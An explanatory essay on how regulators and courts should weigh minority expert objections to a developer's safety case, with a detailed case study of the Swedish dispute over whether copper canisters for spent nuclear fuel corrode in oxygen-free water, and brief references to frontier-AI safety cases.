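# How licensing bodies should weigh minority expert objections to a developer's safety case

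## Safety cases, licences and the problem of expert dissent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. It later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Disasters drove much of this adoption, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Since 2024, researchers and some companies have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

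The developer, which licensing law calls the applicant, is the organisation that submits the safety case and seeks permission. The licensing body is the regulator, court, ministry or panel that allows or refuses the activity. A minority objection occurs when a few qualified experts tell the licensing body that a central technical claim in the safety case is wrong, while most of their field, or most of the reviewing panel, thinks it is right. For example, Sweden planned to bury its spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, and a small group of Swedish researchers reported that copper corrodes in water without oxygen. The licensing body often has to decide before the scientific question is settled, and it cannot refuse permission over every objection, because a large project will nearly always attract some.

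### Claim, argument and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Britain, tells its inspectors to look for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. ONR's *Safety cases* defines claims as assertions about safety, evidence as test results, calculations and operating records, and arguments as the reasoning that connects the two.

Hawkins works through an example with a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Each term must be defined. The pump is the one described in a particular design document, "routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument is that the pump is safe enough if the developer has dealt adequately with each of the three hazards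 in the hazard log, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The evidence would be, for example, test results for the pump.

The hazard log is the obvious weak point in this argument. In the example, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients react allergically to the materials, but the log has no entry for allergy. A single report of such a reaction does not affect the work on blood sugar, but it means that "the pump is safe" no longer follows from "we have dealt with every hazard on the list".

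Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal offers evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the developer had called impossible. An undercutting challenge attacks the link between a claim and its support, and leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, showing that a test rig was out of calibration undercuts a pump's test result without showing that the pump is dangerous. Many minority objections are undercutting challenges, and a licensing body that demands proof of danger will dismiss all of them.

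A developer can honestly answer an objection by showing that it is mistaken. It can also answer honestly when the objection is right, by changing the system or the argument, giving better grounds for trusting the disputed evidence, placing a duty on the system's operator, or monitoring for the feared effect once the system is running.

The damage one good objection can do depends on how the argument is structured. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a reader needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95). If an objection lowered confidence in one component to 80 per cent, confidence in the conclusion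 would drop to about 77 per cent. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that nothing else supports the conclusion. If a developer has several separate lines of argument for the same claim, any one objection does less damage.

### Why the author needs a challenger

The developer nearly always writes its own safety case. For nuclear waste repositories, the International Atomic Energy Agency requires the operator to prepare the case and submit it to the regulator for approval, according to the *Report on the European Pilot Study on the Regulatory Review* (2016). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for AI. The developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. A regulator may also be the reviewer. It makes sense for the developer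 to write the case because it knows the system best and will have to run it safely.

But the developer also wants approval, and people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read ambiguous results in their favour. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research which found that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. The notorious example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that its safety case had missed obvious risks. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military system and recalled the inquiry's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases".

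Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI. Many of these cases conclude that a finished model is safe to release because the developer's tests found nothing wrong with it. Regulators, by contrast, approve an aircraft engine on the basis of design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many. When a case rests mainly on a failure to find problems, its strength depends heavily on who looked for them and how thoroughly.

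There are good reasons to have outsiders challenge a developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues think blind spots are inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommend explicitly tasking people outside the company with finding flaws. Safety case methods already provide for reviewers, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for one such method, concedes that outside reviewers usually come in only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the developer has spent its money and a serious objection is least welcome. The evidence for these concerns comes from accident inquiries and professional experience. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

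### Two ways to be wrong

A licensing body that faces a minority objection can make two errors. It can dismiss a correct objection and allow something dangerous, or it can delay or refuse a safe project because of a mistaken objection. Kaivanto (2025), writing about AI regulation, argues that moderate versions of the precautionary principle and of its rival, the "innovation principle", are compatible, because under both, regulators should count all the losses from each error.

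The same objection, backed by the same evidence, can justify stopping one project but not another, because the possible losses differ. Let p be the probability that the objection is right, L the loss if the project goes ahead and the objection is right, and D the loss from holding the project back if the objection is wrong. Holding back has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is greater than D / (L + D). If L is 99 times D, the break-even probability is one per cent. If L and D are equal, the objection has to be more likely right than wrong to justify holding back.

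Licensing bodies seldom have numbers this clean, least of all for p. Two legal devices do much of the work instead.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays unresolved. A safety case normally puts the burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe a starting assumption that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. Under that rule an undercutting objection can succeed, because the developer has to repair the broken link in its argument. If the objector must instead show that the system is dangerous, the same objection fails. The first arrangement produces more wrongful refusals and the second more wrongful approvals. Vecchione (2017), in *Science for the Environment*, observes more generally that a policy designed to avoid one type of error may make others more likely.

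*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the standard argument against requiring a developer to remove all doubt. A burden of proof that strong is "literally paralyzing", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Refusing a waste repository leaves the waste at the surface, and holding back a medicine leaves patients without it. Sunstein's argument still allows for a heavy burden, and most of the disagreement is about how heavy it should be.

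The other device is the risk criterion, a limit on risk stated in numbers or words. The safety case must show that this limit is met. For nuclear waste repositories, the international standard includes a yearly risk of the order of one in 100,000 to a representative person who might be exposed in future. In a sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher.

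Whether an objection matters depends first on the licensing criterion. Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷, and an objector says that a barrier will fail early, raising the risk to 10⁻⁶. If the limit is 10⁻⁵, the project passes even if the objector is entirely right, so the licensing body need not settle the dispute. A calculation that assumes the objection is right and estimates how bad the result would be is called a bounding calculation.

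If the objector's figure is 10⁻³ and the licensing body gives the objector a five per cent chance of being right, the average risk across the two views is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the limit. The average would fall below the limit only if the body were about 99 per cent sure that the objector is wrong. Not all regulators average over rival theories, and the repository standard refers only to "reasonable assurance". But the calculation shows that a view most experts reject can decide the outcome when the limit is strict and the alleged consequence large.

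### Objections to facts and objections to values

Experts may object to a safety case's factual claims ("The canister will leak within a thousand years") or to the level of risk it treats as acceptable ("One death in 100,000 is too many"). The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, similarly distinguishes risk assessment, the study of what will happen and under what circumstances, from risk management, the policy decision about what, if anything, to do. It criticises US federal regulators for letting the line between them blur.

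The distinction matters because different people have the authority to answer each kind of question. Experiments and calculations can settle the dispute about the canister. Whoever sets the risk criterion decides how many deaths a country should tolerate, and a corrosion chemist has no special standing on that question. Confusing the two kinds of question can let a licensing body dismiss a technical challenge by treating the objector as an opponent of the whole industry, or let an objector who dislikes the industry present that dislike as doubt about the data.

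The separation is never complete, however, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision already weighs one error against the other. *Inductive Risk*, a paper in the philosophy of science, borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Toxicologists who test whether dioxin causes cancer in animals must choose a level of statistical significance, and a stricter level gives fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. Two scientists could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the experiment shows harm. When an objection arrives, a licensing body can usefully ask what result would make the objector withdraw it. If the objector can name one, the dispute is at least partly about facts.

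### Why counting heads misleads

If forty experts support a safety case and two oppose it, the two are often wrong. But the agreement of the forty is weaker evidence if they did not reach their view separately, and experts in a narrow field may have trained in the same few departments, use the same data and take money from the same source.

If n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, then their average is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

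Funding deserves particular attention in licensing because the rules make the developer a main source of it. The international requirements for waste repositories oblige the operator to conduct or commission the research on which safety depends. The developer should pay to prove its case, but as a result many of the people who know most about a given barrier will have worked for the developer. Buhl and colleagues point out that AI expertise is likewise concentrated in the companies that build the models. Agreement among such experts is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, though this does not show that they are wrong or insincere.

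Objectors can be just as dependent on one another. Three dissenters from the same laboratory who rely on the same apparatus should count as little more than one. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which offers a standard form for recording challenges to a safety case, asks reviewers to record the source of each challenge because sources have different biases and gaps. It would be at least as useful to record the same information about the experts who support the developer's case.

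The number of experts on each side also doesn't show who has done the relevant work. A lone objector may be the only person who ran the experiment, while the majority has only read about it and found the result implausible. The objector's result may equally be due to faulty apparatus. Having somebody else repeat the experiment will usually show which is the case, which a vote cannot do.

### What a procedure has to settle

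Five features of a licensing procedure largely determine what happens to a minority objection, and they can be used to compare a court with a medicines regulator or an AI company.

The first question is who may object. Outside dissent comes from researchers with no role in the review, and inside dissent from the licensing body's own staff or panel members. Outsiders can usually speak freely but may not have seen the developer's data, and Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases may not be fully public. Insiders are more likely to have read the file, but their superiors or fellow panel members can overrule them, and the public may never hear of their dissent.

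Procedures also differ in what an objection must contain to pass the admissibility test, which determines whether the licensing body has to examine it. A lenient test can leave the body with more weak objections than it can handle, but a strict one can require evidence that only the developer holds.

The most valuable evidence on an objection is a discriminating test, an experiment whose result would differ depending on whether the developer or the objector is right. Who designs and pays for the test also matters, because if the developer does both, the objector may not accept the result.

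Someone must also have a duty to answer objections. According to the European pilot study, the developer should consider rival interpretations of the evidence and, where the evidence is ambiguous, address how likely each is and what would follow if it were correct. Other procedures leave the reply to the licensing body or require no reply.

If the objection stays unresolved, the burden of proof determines whether the default is to grant or refuse the licence. Many licensing bodies also have an option in between, a staged licence, which gives permission in steps and requires an updated safety case for each. ONR's guidance allows a project to enter its next stage with an issue still open if the developer justifies going ahead and has a plan to resolve it. Whether that protects anyone depends on how easily the licensing body can still refuse permission at the next stage, after the developer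 has built more and spent more.

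## Does copper corrode in oxygen-free water? The experiments

Sweden plans to bury its spent nuclear fuel about 500 metres down in the bedrock at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. The design, KBS-3, has three barriers. The fuel goes into a canister with a load-bearing cast-iron insert and a copper shell 50 millimetres thick. Bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water, fills the space around each canister, and the rock is the third barrier. The developer is the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which expects to bury about 6,000 canisters.

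The copper has to keep groundwater away from the fuel for a very long time. Staff of the regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), summarise the case in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023). The risk criterion limits the yearly risk of harm to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group, and SSM applies this limit mainly to the first 100,000 years.

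SKB chose copper in 1978, partly because chemists believed that water without dissolved oxygen could not corrode it. Lumps of metallic copper that have survived in the ground supported this view. After closure, air trapped in the clay would corrode a little of the shell until the oxygen ran out. After that, SKB expected only sulphide in the groundwater to attack the copper, and very little sulphide can get through the clay.

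### Why hydrogen matters

A metal corrodes when its atoms give up electrons to something else, usually oxygen. Without oxygen, the hydrogen in water can take the electrons instead, and the reaction for copper would be

2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

The reaction runs forward only until the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. Strömberg and colleagues put that pressure at about 10⁻⁹ bar for the known oxide, Cu₂O, and other calculations put it many orders of magnitude lower. By any of these estimates, a trace of hydrogen is enough to protect the copper. A much higher hydrogen pressure above copper in pure water would mean that another reaction was occurring or that the hydrogen was coming from somewhere else.

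Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, reported such hydrogen in 1986. Eriksen, Ndalamba and Grenthe tested the claim in *On the Corrosion of Copper in Pure Water* (1989), with funding from SKB. They sealed copper foil in glass vessels with argon-purged water and sampled the gas for 61 days. They detected no hydrogen, with a detection limit of about ten parts per million. The foil had corroded slightly, which they attributed to leftover oxygen, and they suspected that Hultquist's hydrogen probe had deteriorated.

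The journal printed the paper with an editor's note quoting a reviewer who thought that thermodynamic arguments, which mostly hold for simplified systems, might not be enough to dismiss an experimental result. A later critic pointed out that oxygen still in the vessels weakened the null result, because the oxygen would have reacted with any hydrogen that formed.

### The palladium experiment

In *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (2007), Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark of the KTH group conceded that humidity had disturbed the old probe. They replaced it with two steel chambers separated by a thin palladium membrane, which lets only hydrogen through. Copper foil lay in a glass of deionised water in the lower chamber. The upper chamber started as a vacuum, so any rise in pressure there should have come from hydrogen.

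The copper used up the remaining oxygen over about 1,280 hours. Hydrogen then began to appear, and at 73 °C its pressure levelled off at about 10⁻³ bar, a million times the pressure that Strömberg and colleagues give for the known oxide. A run without copper produced no detectable hydrogen. The foil also gained about 1.5 milligrams, but the vessel had held only 0.8 milligrams of oxygen gas. The group concluded that the rest of the gain came from the water.

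To explain why the hydrogen rose so high, Szakálos and colleagues proposed an unfamiliar corrosion product containing hydrogen as well as copper and oxygen. They wrote it as HₓCuOᵧ, with x and y both close to one. In other versions of the proposal, it is copper hydroxide, CuOH. This was the weakest part of the argument, because X-ray diffraction of the corroded samples matched only the ordinary oxides. The group replied that nobody had examined the product in place, before air could change it.

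### From hydrogen to a metre of copper

The dispute became urgent two years later, when Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues argued in *Water Corrodes Copper* (2009) that a canister might need more than one metre of copper to last 100,000 years. Losing one metre in that time means an average of 10 micrometres a year, while the 50-millimetre shell allows for an average of 0.5.

That metre was an extrapolation from a handful of very different exposures: a 20-hour measurement of copper leaving a gold alloy, seven weeks of copper in distilled water, a copper rod that had stood in water for 15 years, and coins from the warship *Wasa*, which sank in 1628 and was raised in 1961. On logarithmic scales, the points lay near a straight line, which the researchers extended to 100,000 years. The slope implied that corrosion speeds up with time, which they attributed to hydrogen entering the metal.

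Oxygen had penetrated the rod to a depth of about 35 micrometres in 15 years, or 2.3 micrometres a year. At a constant rate, corrosion would get through the canister's copper shell in a little over 20,000 years. But it is doubtful that the rod and the coins had been in water free of both oxygen and sulphide. SKB blamed sulphide in the seabed for the damage to the coins. The corrosion chemist David Shoesmith suspected that air had leaked into the rod's vessel, since a little dissolved oxygen corrodes copper faster than either none or a lot. If they were right, the line on the graph joined different kinds of corrosion, and extending it would not predict how fast a sealed canister would corrode.

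### The 2009 workshop

On 16 November 2009 the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, which advises the government, brought the two sides together in Stockholm before an audience of almost 300. SKB, KTH, SSM and the Council all helped choose the four-member panel. The Council's *Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion in Aqueous Environments* (2009) includes a signed statement from each member, so their disagreements are on record.

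The panel was more balanced than independent, because it included members with ties to each side. Gaik Khuan Chuah, a chemist at the National University of Singapore, co-wrote *Water Corrodes Copper*. Shoesmith held a university chair in nuclear fuel disposal that a Canadian power company helped fund.

Shoesmith rejected the claim most firmly. He found no evidence that water alone could sustain significant corrosion of copper, and calculations presented at the meeting showed that the proposed corrosion product was unstable. He accepted that tiny copper particles, left behind as an old oxide film broke down, might produce hydrogen for a while.

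Ronald Latanision of MIT also doubted the claim, but wanted a decisive experiment. He recalled that polywater, a supposed new form of water, had turned out to be an experimental artefact. He also recalled that experts had doubted a French report that pure water could crack a nickel alloy used in reactors, and that the report had proved correct. He asked for an independent laboratory with independent funding to repeat the KTH experiment closely. Even if the effect was real, he thought the slow movement of water through the clay would keep corrosion very low.

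Chuah wanted KTH, SKB and an unbiased third party to run a joint study, with the KTH researchers advising on the conditions that had produced their results. She was most critical of the developer's side. Posiva, SKB's Finnish counterpart, had published a 30-day test in which the gas sample failed, and nobody seemed to have repeated the experiment, though it was simple. She wondered whether anyone read such reports critically.

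Digby Macdonald of Pennsylvania State University thought that the conflicting measurements might both be right. Whether copper corrodes in pure water depends on how much dissolved copper and hydrogen the water already contains. If there is almost none of either, corrosion starts and then stops as they build up, but if there is slightly more, it never starts. His calculation for sulphide was less favourable to SKB. He found that sulphide raised the threshold for immunity from corrosion by a factor of about 10²⁷, and he thought copper was very unlikely to be immune in real groundwater.

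The panel agreed that copper can in principle react with pure water, and that the dispute was about how far the reaction goes. It lacked evidence on what the corrosion product is, how fast copper corrodes, and how it behaves in realistic repository conditions.

Macdonald and Latanision met again at MIT in November 2010, with a consultant who had worked for SKB and two people from the Council. Chuah, Shoesmith and the KTH researchers did not attend. The Council's *Minutes of the discussion workshop on Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion in Aqueous Environments* (2010) record a firmer verdict than the year before. The group concluded that the mechanism was unproven and that, even if real, it would not matter for the canisters, because hydrogen and dissolved copper would escape too slowly through the clay. They still recommended that a third party repeat the experiment.

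### Attempts to repeat it

SSM and a Finnish research programme paid for the repeat experiment closest to what Latanision had asked for. Becker and Hermansson (2011) describe the work, done at the Swedish laboratory Studsvik Nuclear, in *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen*. They copied the palladium apparatus and ran it twice with copper foil and once with platinum, which should not corrode. Each run lasted about three weeks, mostly at 60 °C. Leaks forced SSM to cut the experimental programme back considerably.

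In the copper runs, the pressure above the membrane reached 0.088 and 0.068 millibars, compared with 0.003 for platinum. Mass spectrometry confirmed that the gas included hydrogen. In its foreword, SSM called corrosion "the most obvious explanation". This was a success for the objectors, because a laboratory working for the regulator had seen an effect not seen in earlier attempts. But the pressure stayed far below the KTH plateau of about one millibar, and Becker and Hermansson inferred a corrosion rate of only about two nanometres a year. They called that figure speculative, since some hydrogen could have stayed in the metal.

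In 2014 SKB paid Studsvik to run the same equipment again, without copper foil. Studsvik Nuclear's *Additional measurements regarding corrosion of copper in oxygen free environment* (2014) reports that the pressure with platinum at 60 °C rose by 0.0020 millibars a day, more than ten times as fast as in the first platinum run. The copper runs had averaged 0.0053 and 0.0031 over a comparable period. Pressure rose even when the vessel held neither metal nor water, and the laboratory did not look for the cause. The rerun weakened the earlier comparison between copper and platinum, but it did not show that copper is immune to corrosion in oxygen-free water.

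Boman, Ottosson and colleagues (2014), chemists at Uppsala University also working for SKB, changed the experiment in *Corrosion of copper in ultrapure water*. They used copper of 99.9999 per cent purity, stripped off its oxide film and handled it in a box of dry nitrogen. They ran three pressure vessels at 50 °C, only one of which contained copper. Hydrogen built up in much the same way in all three, and they suspected that it came from the steel. They also opened other vessels after one, three and six months and searched the copper surface for a corrosion product. A technique that can detect less than a single layer of atoms showed only metallic copper. They estimated that the corrosion rate was probably less than one nanometre a year.

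The group then rebuilt the apparatus with thinner steel, baked it at up to 450 °C to drive out hydrogen, and fixed a leak around the membrane. Ottosson, Boman and colleagues report in *Copper in ultrapure water* (2016) that they found no significant hydrogen above the new, lower background, and still no corrosion product after 29 months.

The one exception was copper scratched with silicon carbide, which gave off extra hydrogen, while copper scratched with diamond did not. Silicon carbide grains had lodged in the soft metal and would not wash off. Szakálos and colleagues and the Studsvik team had both polished their foil with silicon carbide paper, so such grains may explain part of what they saw. The grains cannot explain everything, because the KTH group reported hydrogen in 2009 from foil it had not polished.

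The Uppsala experiments are the strongest evidence against the KTH claim, because they looked directly for the corrosion product as well as for hydrogen, which has other sources. However, they were not the study the panel had requested. SKB paid for them, and the chemists deliberately used purer materials instead of reproducing the KTH conditions, so a determined objector could still say that the experiments tested a different system.

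The KTH researchers meanwhile ran one of their own vessels for almost 19,000 hours. *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O₂ and the detection of produced hydrogen* (Hultquist, Graham and colleagues, 2015) again reported pressures of around a millibar, rising with temperature. To address the suspicion about steel, the researchers ran another test in a titanium vessel and found a similar pressure. Surface analysis suggested a hydroxide, but they had exposed the copper to air before examining it. SSM, which published an earlier report of the work as *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (2013), warned that handling might have altered the surface.

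In the 2015 paper, the KTH group also estimated a corrosion rate of 0.01 to 0.1 micrometres a year at room temperature, based on the gas measurements and an allowance for hydrogen absorbed by the metal. This rate matters more for the canister than the argument over hydrogen. Even the upper figure is a hundredth of the average rate behind the one-metre claim.

| Source of the rate | Micrometres a year | Copper lost in 100,000 years at that rate |
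|---|---|---|
| Hultquist and colleagues, 2009 extrapolation | 10 (average) | 1 m |
| Limit set by the 50 mm shell | 0.5 | 50 mm |
| Hultquist and colleagues, 2015 | 0.01–0.1 | 1–10 mm |
| Becker and Hermansson | about 0.002 | about 0.2 mm |
| Boman and colleagues | probably under 0.001 | under 0.1 mm |

These are laboratory rates in pure water, but a canister will sit in wet clay, where the reaction can continue only as fast as hydrogen leaves the copper surface. A rough bounding calculation assumes that the KTH group is right and hydrogen builds up to 10⁻³ bar at the canister. It also assumes that the clay slows hydrogen no more than still water would, that the path outwards is only 10 centimetres long, and that there is no hydrogen at the far end. Diffusion would then remove hydrogen fast enough for about 0.02 micrometres of copper to corrode a year, or 2 millimetres in 100,000 years.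 The estimate leaves out hydrogen that enters the metal, and it fails if the clay washes away and water flows past the canister. It still shows why SSM could regard the reaction as unimportant without first proving that it does not happen.

It is still open to argument whether copper in very pure water gives off a little hydrogen by some unknown reaction, although the missing corrosion product is strong evidence against it. The separate claim that pure water would consume a metre of copper now has very little support.

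### Twenty years in heated clay

SKB also tested copper in conditions much closer to those of a repository, in its Long Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT) at the Äspö underground laboratory in southern Sweden. Each test parcel was a heated copper tube surrounded by bentonite clay, with small copper plates in the clay (Hicks, Baldwin and Scully, 2021, *Quality assurance review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment*). SKB first planned to recover two of the parcels after five years but left them for 20. Critics objected to the delay. According to SSM (2021), SKB answered that internal documents from 1999 had already mentioned a 20-year run. SKB lifted the parcels in 2019 and published its corrosion analysis in September 2020.

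The copper had corroded. Critics attributed this to the reaction with oxygen-free water, while SSM attributed it to air trapped in the clay at the start. Strömberg and colleagues set out SSM's two reasons. The corrosion products were of the kind that forms when oxygen is present, and the damage after 20 years was similar to that in parcels SKB had recovered after only a few years. If the copper had kept reacting with water at a steady, appreciable rate, much more of it should have been lost in the older parcels.

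The second reason is a good one, but the experiment was poorly suited to measuring small effects. Lindén (2021), writing for an environmental group, points out that SKB designed LOT to study clay and had not characterised the copper plates beforehand for a corrosion measurement. At the Studsvik rate of two nanometres a year, 20 years of corrosion would remove 0.04 micrometres of copper, which would be very hard to detect beneath the oxide formed in the first months. LOT is therefore evidence against fast corrosion by water, but it provides little evidence about slow corrosion. In one part of the experiment, SSM also saw reasonably convincing signs that sulphide had begun to attack the copper, as everyone had expected it eventually would.

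### Sulphide, radiation and cracking

As the licence review went on, the objectors put more weight on other ways a canister could fail. These objections do not depend on the hydrogen experiments, so a licensing body that rejected the one-metre claim would still have to answer them.

Both sides agree that sulphide corrodes copper without oxygen. They disagree about how much sulphide will reach the canisters and whether it will corrode the surface evenly. SSM's consultants modelled a harsh case for even corrosion, which is limited by the supply of sulphide. They assumed that the clay had largely eroded around every canister and that sulphide stayed at the top of the range measured in the groundwater. Only a few of the 6,000 canisters failed within a million years in this case.

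Pitting concentrates the same sulphide on small spots. It normally requires a dense protective film that breaks down in places. In its 2011 application, SKB asserted that copper sulphide would form only porous, unprotective films, which would rule out this kind of pitting. By 2019 SKB accepted that a denser film might form where a lot of sulphide reaches the copper, and that a form of pitting could follow. Experiments that SSM commissioned from Macdonald produced protective films at lower sulphide levels too. Pure copper showed a tendency to pit, but the phosphorus-containing copper that SKB intends to use did not, for reasons nobody could explain.

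The original argument for excluding pits was therefore too strong. SSM still judged the effect on safety to be small, because pits are typically 4 to 25 times as deep as the average corrosion, and where the clay is intact the average is so low that even pits 25 times as deep would leave plenty of copper.

Radiation from the fuel splits water into substances that corrode copper, but the thick canister blocks much of the radiation and the main sources decay early, so the direct loss of metal is minor. Christofer Leygraf of KTH and Szakálos argued in 2019 that radiation might also make the copper brittle. SSM expected any such effect to be small, but recommended repeating the relevant tests on the canister material because they had used pure copper.

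Hydrogen could also embrittle the shell if it collects inside the metal. At the 2009 workshop, Latanision and Shoesmith both considered the evidence for this weak. The KTH group had presented a heavily corroded sample that cracked when bent, but Shoesmith called this evidence speculative. Latanision knew of no case in which hydrogen had made oxygen-free copper fail in this way, and asked for an independent test.

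Stress corrosion cracking is the hardest of these mechanisms to bound. It needs tension in the copper and a steady supply of sulphide at the same place, and a crack can go through the shell while consuming very little metal. A limit on total sulphide therefore protects much less against cracking than against uniform corrosion. Strömberg and colleagues report that no study had produced anything like a crack at sulphide concentrations below one millimole per litre, about a hundred times the top of the groundwater range they use. They thought problems were most likely early on, before the clay had swollen tight, and suggested keeping reactive organic matter out of the clay so that microbes would make less sulphide.

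In March 2021, while the government was still considering the licence, a KTH team under Jinshan Pan reported new evidence on cracking. The team had kept copper for two months in artificial groundwater with one millimole of sulphide per litre, then examined it with high-energy X-rays. The crystal structure near the surface had deformed unevenly. The team inferred that hydrogen, and probably sulphur, had entered along the boundaries between the metal's grains, and saw a potential risk of cracking and embrittlement in a repository.

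Two SKB employees and a consultant published a comment in the same journal in 2022. They disputed that hydrogen had caused the deformation, questioned the team's computer modelling and rejected the conclusions about a repository. The environmental organisations' nuclear waste group, MKG, quotes the team's reply in *KTH-forskare avvisar SKB-kritik av viktig kopparstudie* ("KTH researchers reject SKB criticism of important copper study"). Pan and colleagues agreed that clear conclusions would need more kinds of measurement, but argued that a low total amount of hydrogen in the metal proves little if the hydrogen gathers at the grain boundaries.

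The sulphide concentration limits what the experiment can show about Forsmark, because earlier studies had found no cracks below that concentration. The team answered that a safety assessment should cover unlikely events, including damage to the clay, as well as expected conditions. It added that a calculation of how many millimetres of copper will corrode away is valid only if the copper corrodes evenly, and does not account for cracking.

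## How Sweden and Finland decided on the copper canister

SKB applied in March 2011 for permission to build the repository at Forsmark. Two bodies reviewed the application in parallel and advised the government, which made the final decision. SSM reviewed it under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court in Nacka reviewed it under the Environmental Code, Sweden's general environmental law. Both gave their advice on 23 January 2018. SSM recommended approval, but the court considered the repository permissible only if SKB first produced better evidence about the canister.

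In its advice, the court accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment, but withheld its approval on the canister. It also wanted someone to settle who would be responsible for the repository in the distant future. Both sides described this advice in terms that suited them. SKB called it positive in several important respects, while MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* reported that the court had said no.

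### One canister, two questions

SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* attributes the conflict partly to differences between the two laws. SSM licenses in stages, so in 2018 it had to judge whether SKB had the potential to meet the safety requirements. The court had to say yes or no based on the documents in front of it. SKB had an interest in making the disagreement look procedural, but the court's reasoning supports this explanation.

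The two bodies were also closer on the science than their verdicts were. According to *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information* (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), SSM had its own list of canister questions for SKB to resolve at the next stage, mainly about pitting, stress corrosion cracking and hydrogen embrittlement. All three were also on the court's list. On these questions, SSM and the court disagreed mostly about whether SKB had to answer before or after it received permission.

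### How the court weighed the objections

Two judges, two technical councillors and two special members heard the case. They visited SKB's sites and held hearings in three towns, where both SKB and opponents of its application, including the KTH researchers, presented evidence. The court's advice was unanimous, and Nacka District Court's *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018) sets out the reasoning.

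The court put a heavy burden of proof on SKB, but one that a developer could reasonably meet. SKB had to demonstrate safety fully for the first 1,000 years after closure, but the court did not expect a full investigation of leaks after 100,000 years or more. It accepted some uncertainty, provided the total was small relative to SSM's risk criterion.

To assess the objections, the court started from SKB's safety case, a document of about 900 pages in which SKB concludes that the repository meets the criterion. The court then looked for uncertainties anywhere in the record, including the opponents' written submissions and testimony, and compared them with those SKB had already taken into account. Finally, it asked whether the uncertainties SKB had left out were significant for that conclusion. Minor ones did not count against SKB.

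| Barrier | Uncertainties the court found | Did SKB's analysis include them? | Did they matter against the risk criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | Minor ones, such as erosion and the effect of chloride | Yes | No |
| Rock | Small ones, such as the coastal site and rock disturbed by the building work | Only some | No |
| Canister | Five issues | Mostly not | Yes, taken together |

The five canister issues were:

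- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide
- hydrogen embrittlement
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement

The court also raised the sauna effect as a complication for pitting and cracking. A new canister is hot, so groundwater that seeps into its hole may evaporate and leave salt behind. If the vapour escapes and water keeps seeping in, the salt near the copper could become concentrated enough to speed up corrosion.

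SKB's calculated risk was well below the limit, and the court accepted that this margin left room for some further uncertainty. But it judged the five issues too serious for the margin to cover. SKB would have to investigate them, include any remaining uncertainty in its safety case, and calculate a new overall risk to compare with the limit. The court left the choice of experiments to SKB.

The court also refused to give any weight to research that SKB planned to do after the decision. SKB had to provide evidence before the decision that the repository would be safe in the long term, but it could settle some details afterwards. For example, the court let SKB specify the sealing method much later, since workers will seal the repository some 70 years after construction starts.

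This method treats dissent well. An objector only had to identify a doubt that SKB had left out and that might change the result, not prove that the canister would leak. But an objection did not succeed merely because a qualified person had raised it, as the table shows for the clay and the rock.

The last step is the weakest because the court's summary contains no estimates of how much copper each process might remove or how much each might add to the risk. Without these, a reader cannot tell which of the five issues the court would have found serious on its own. Corrosion in oxygen-free water probably was not one of them, since even the KTH group's 2015 rate would leave most of the copper shell intact after 100,000 years. Cracking is a much stronger candidate because it needs little loss of metal.

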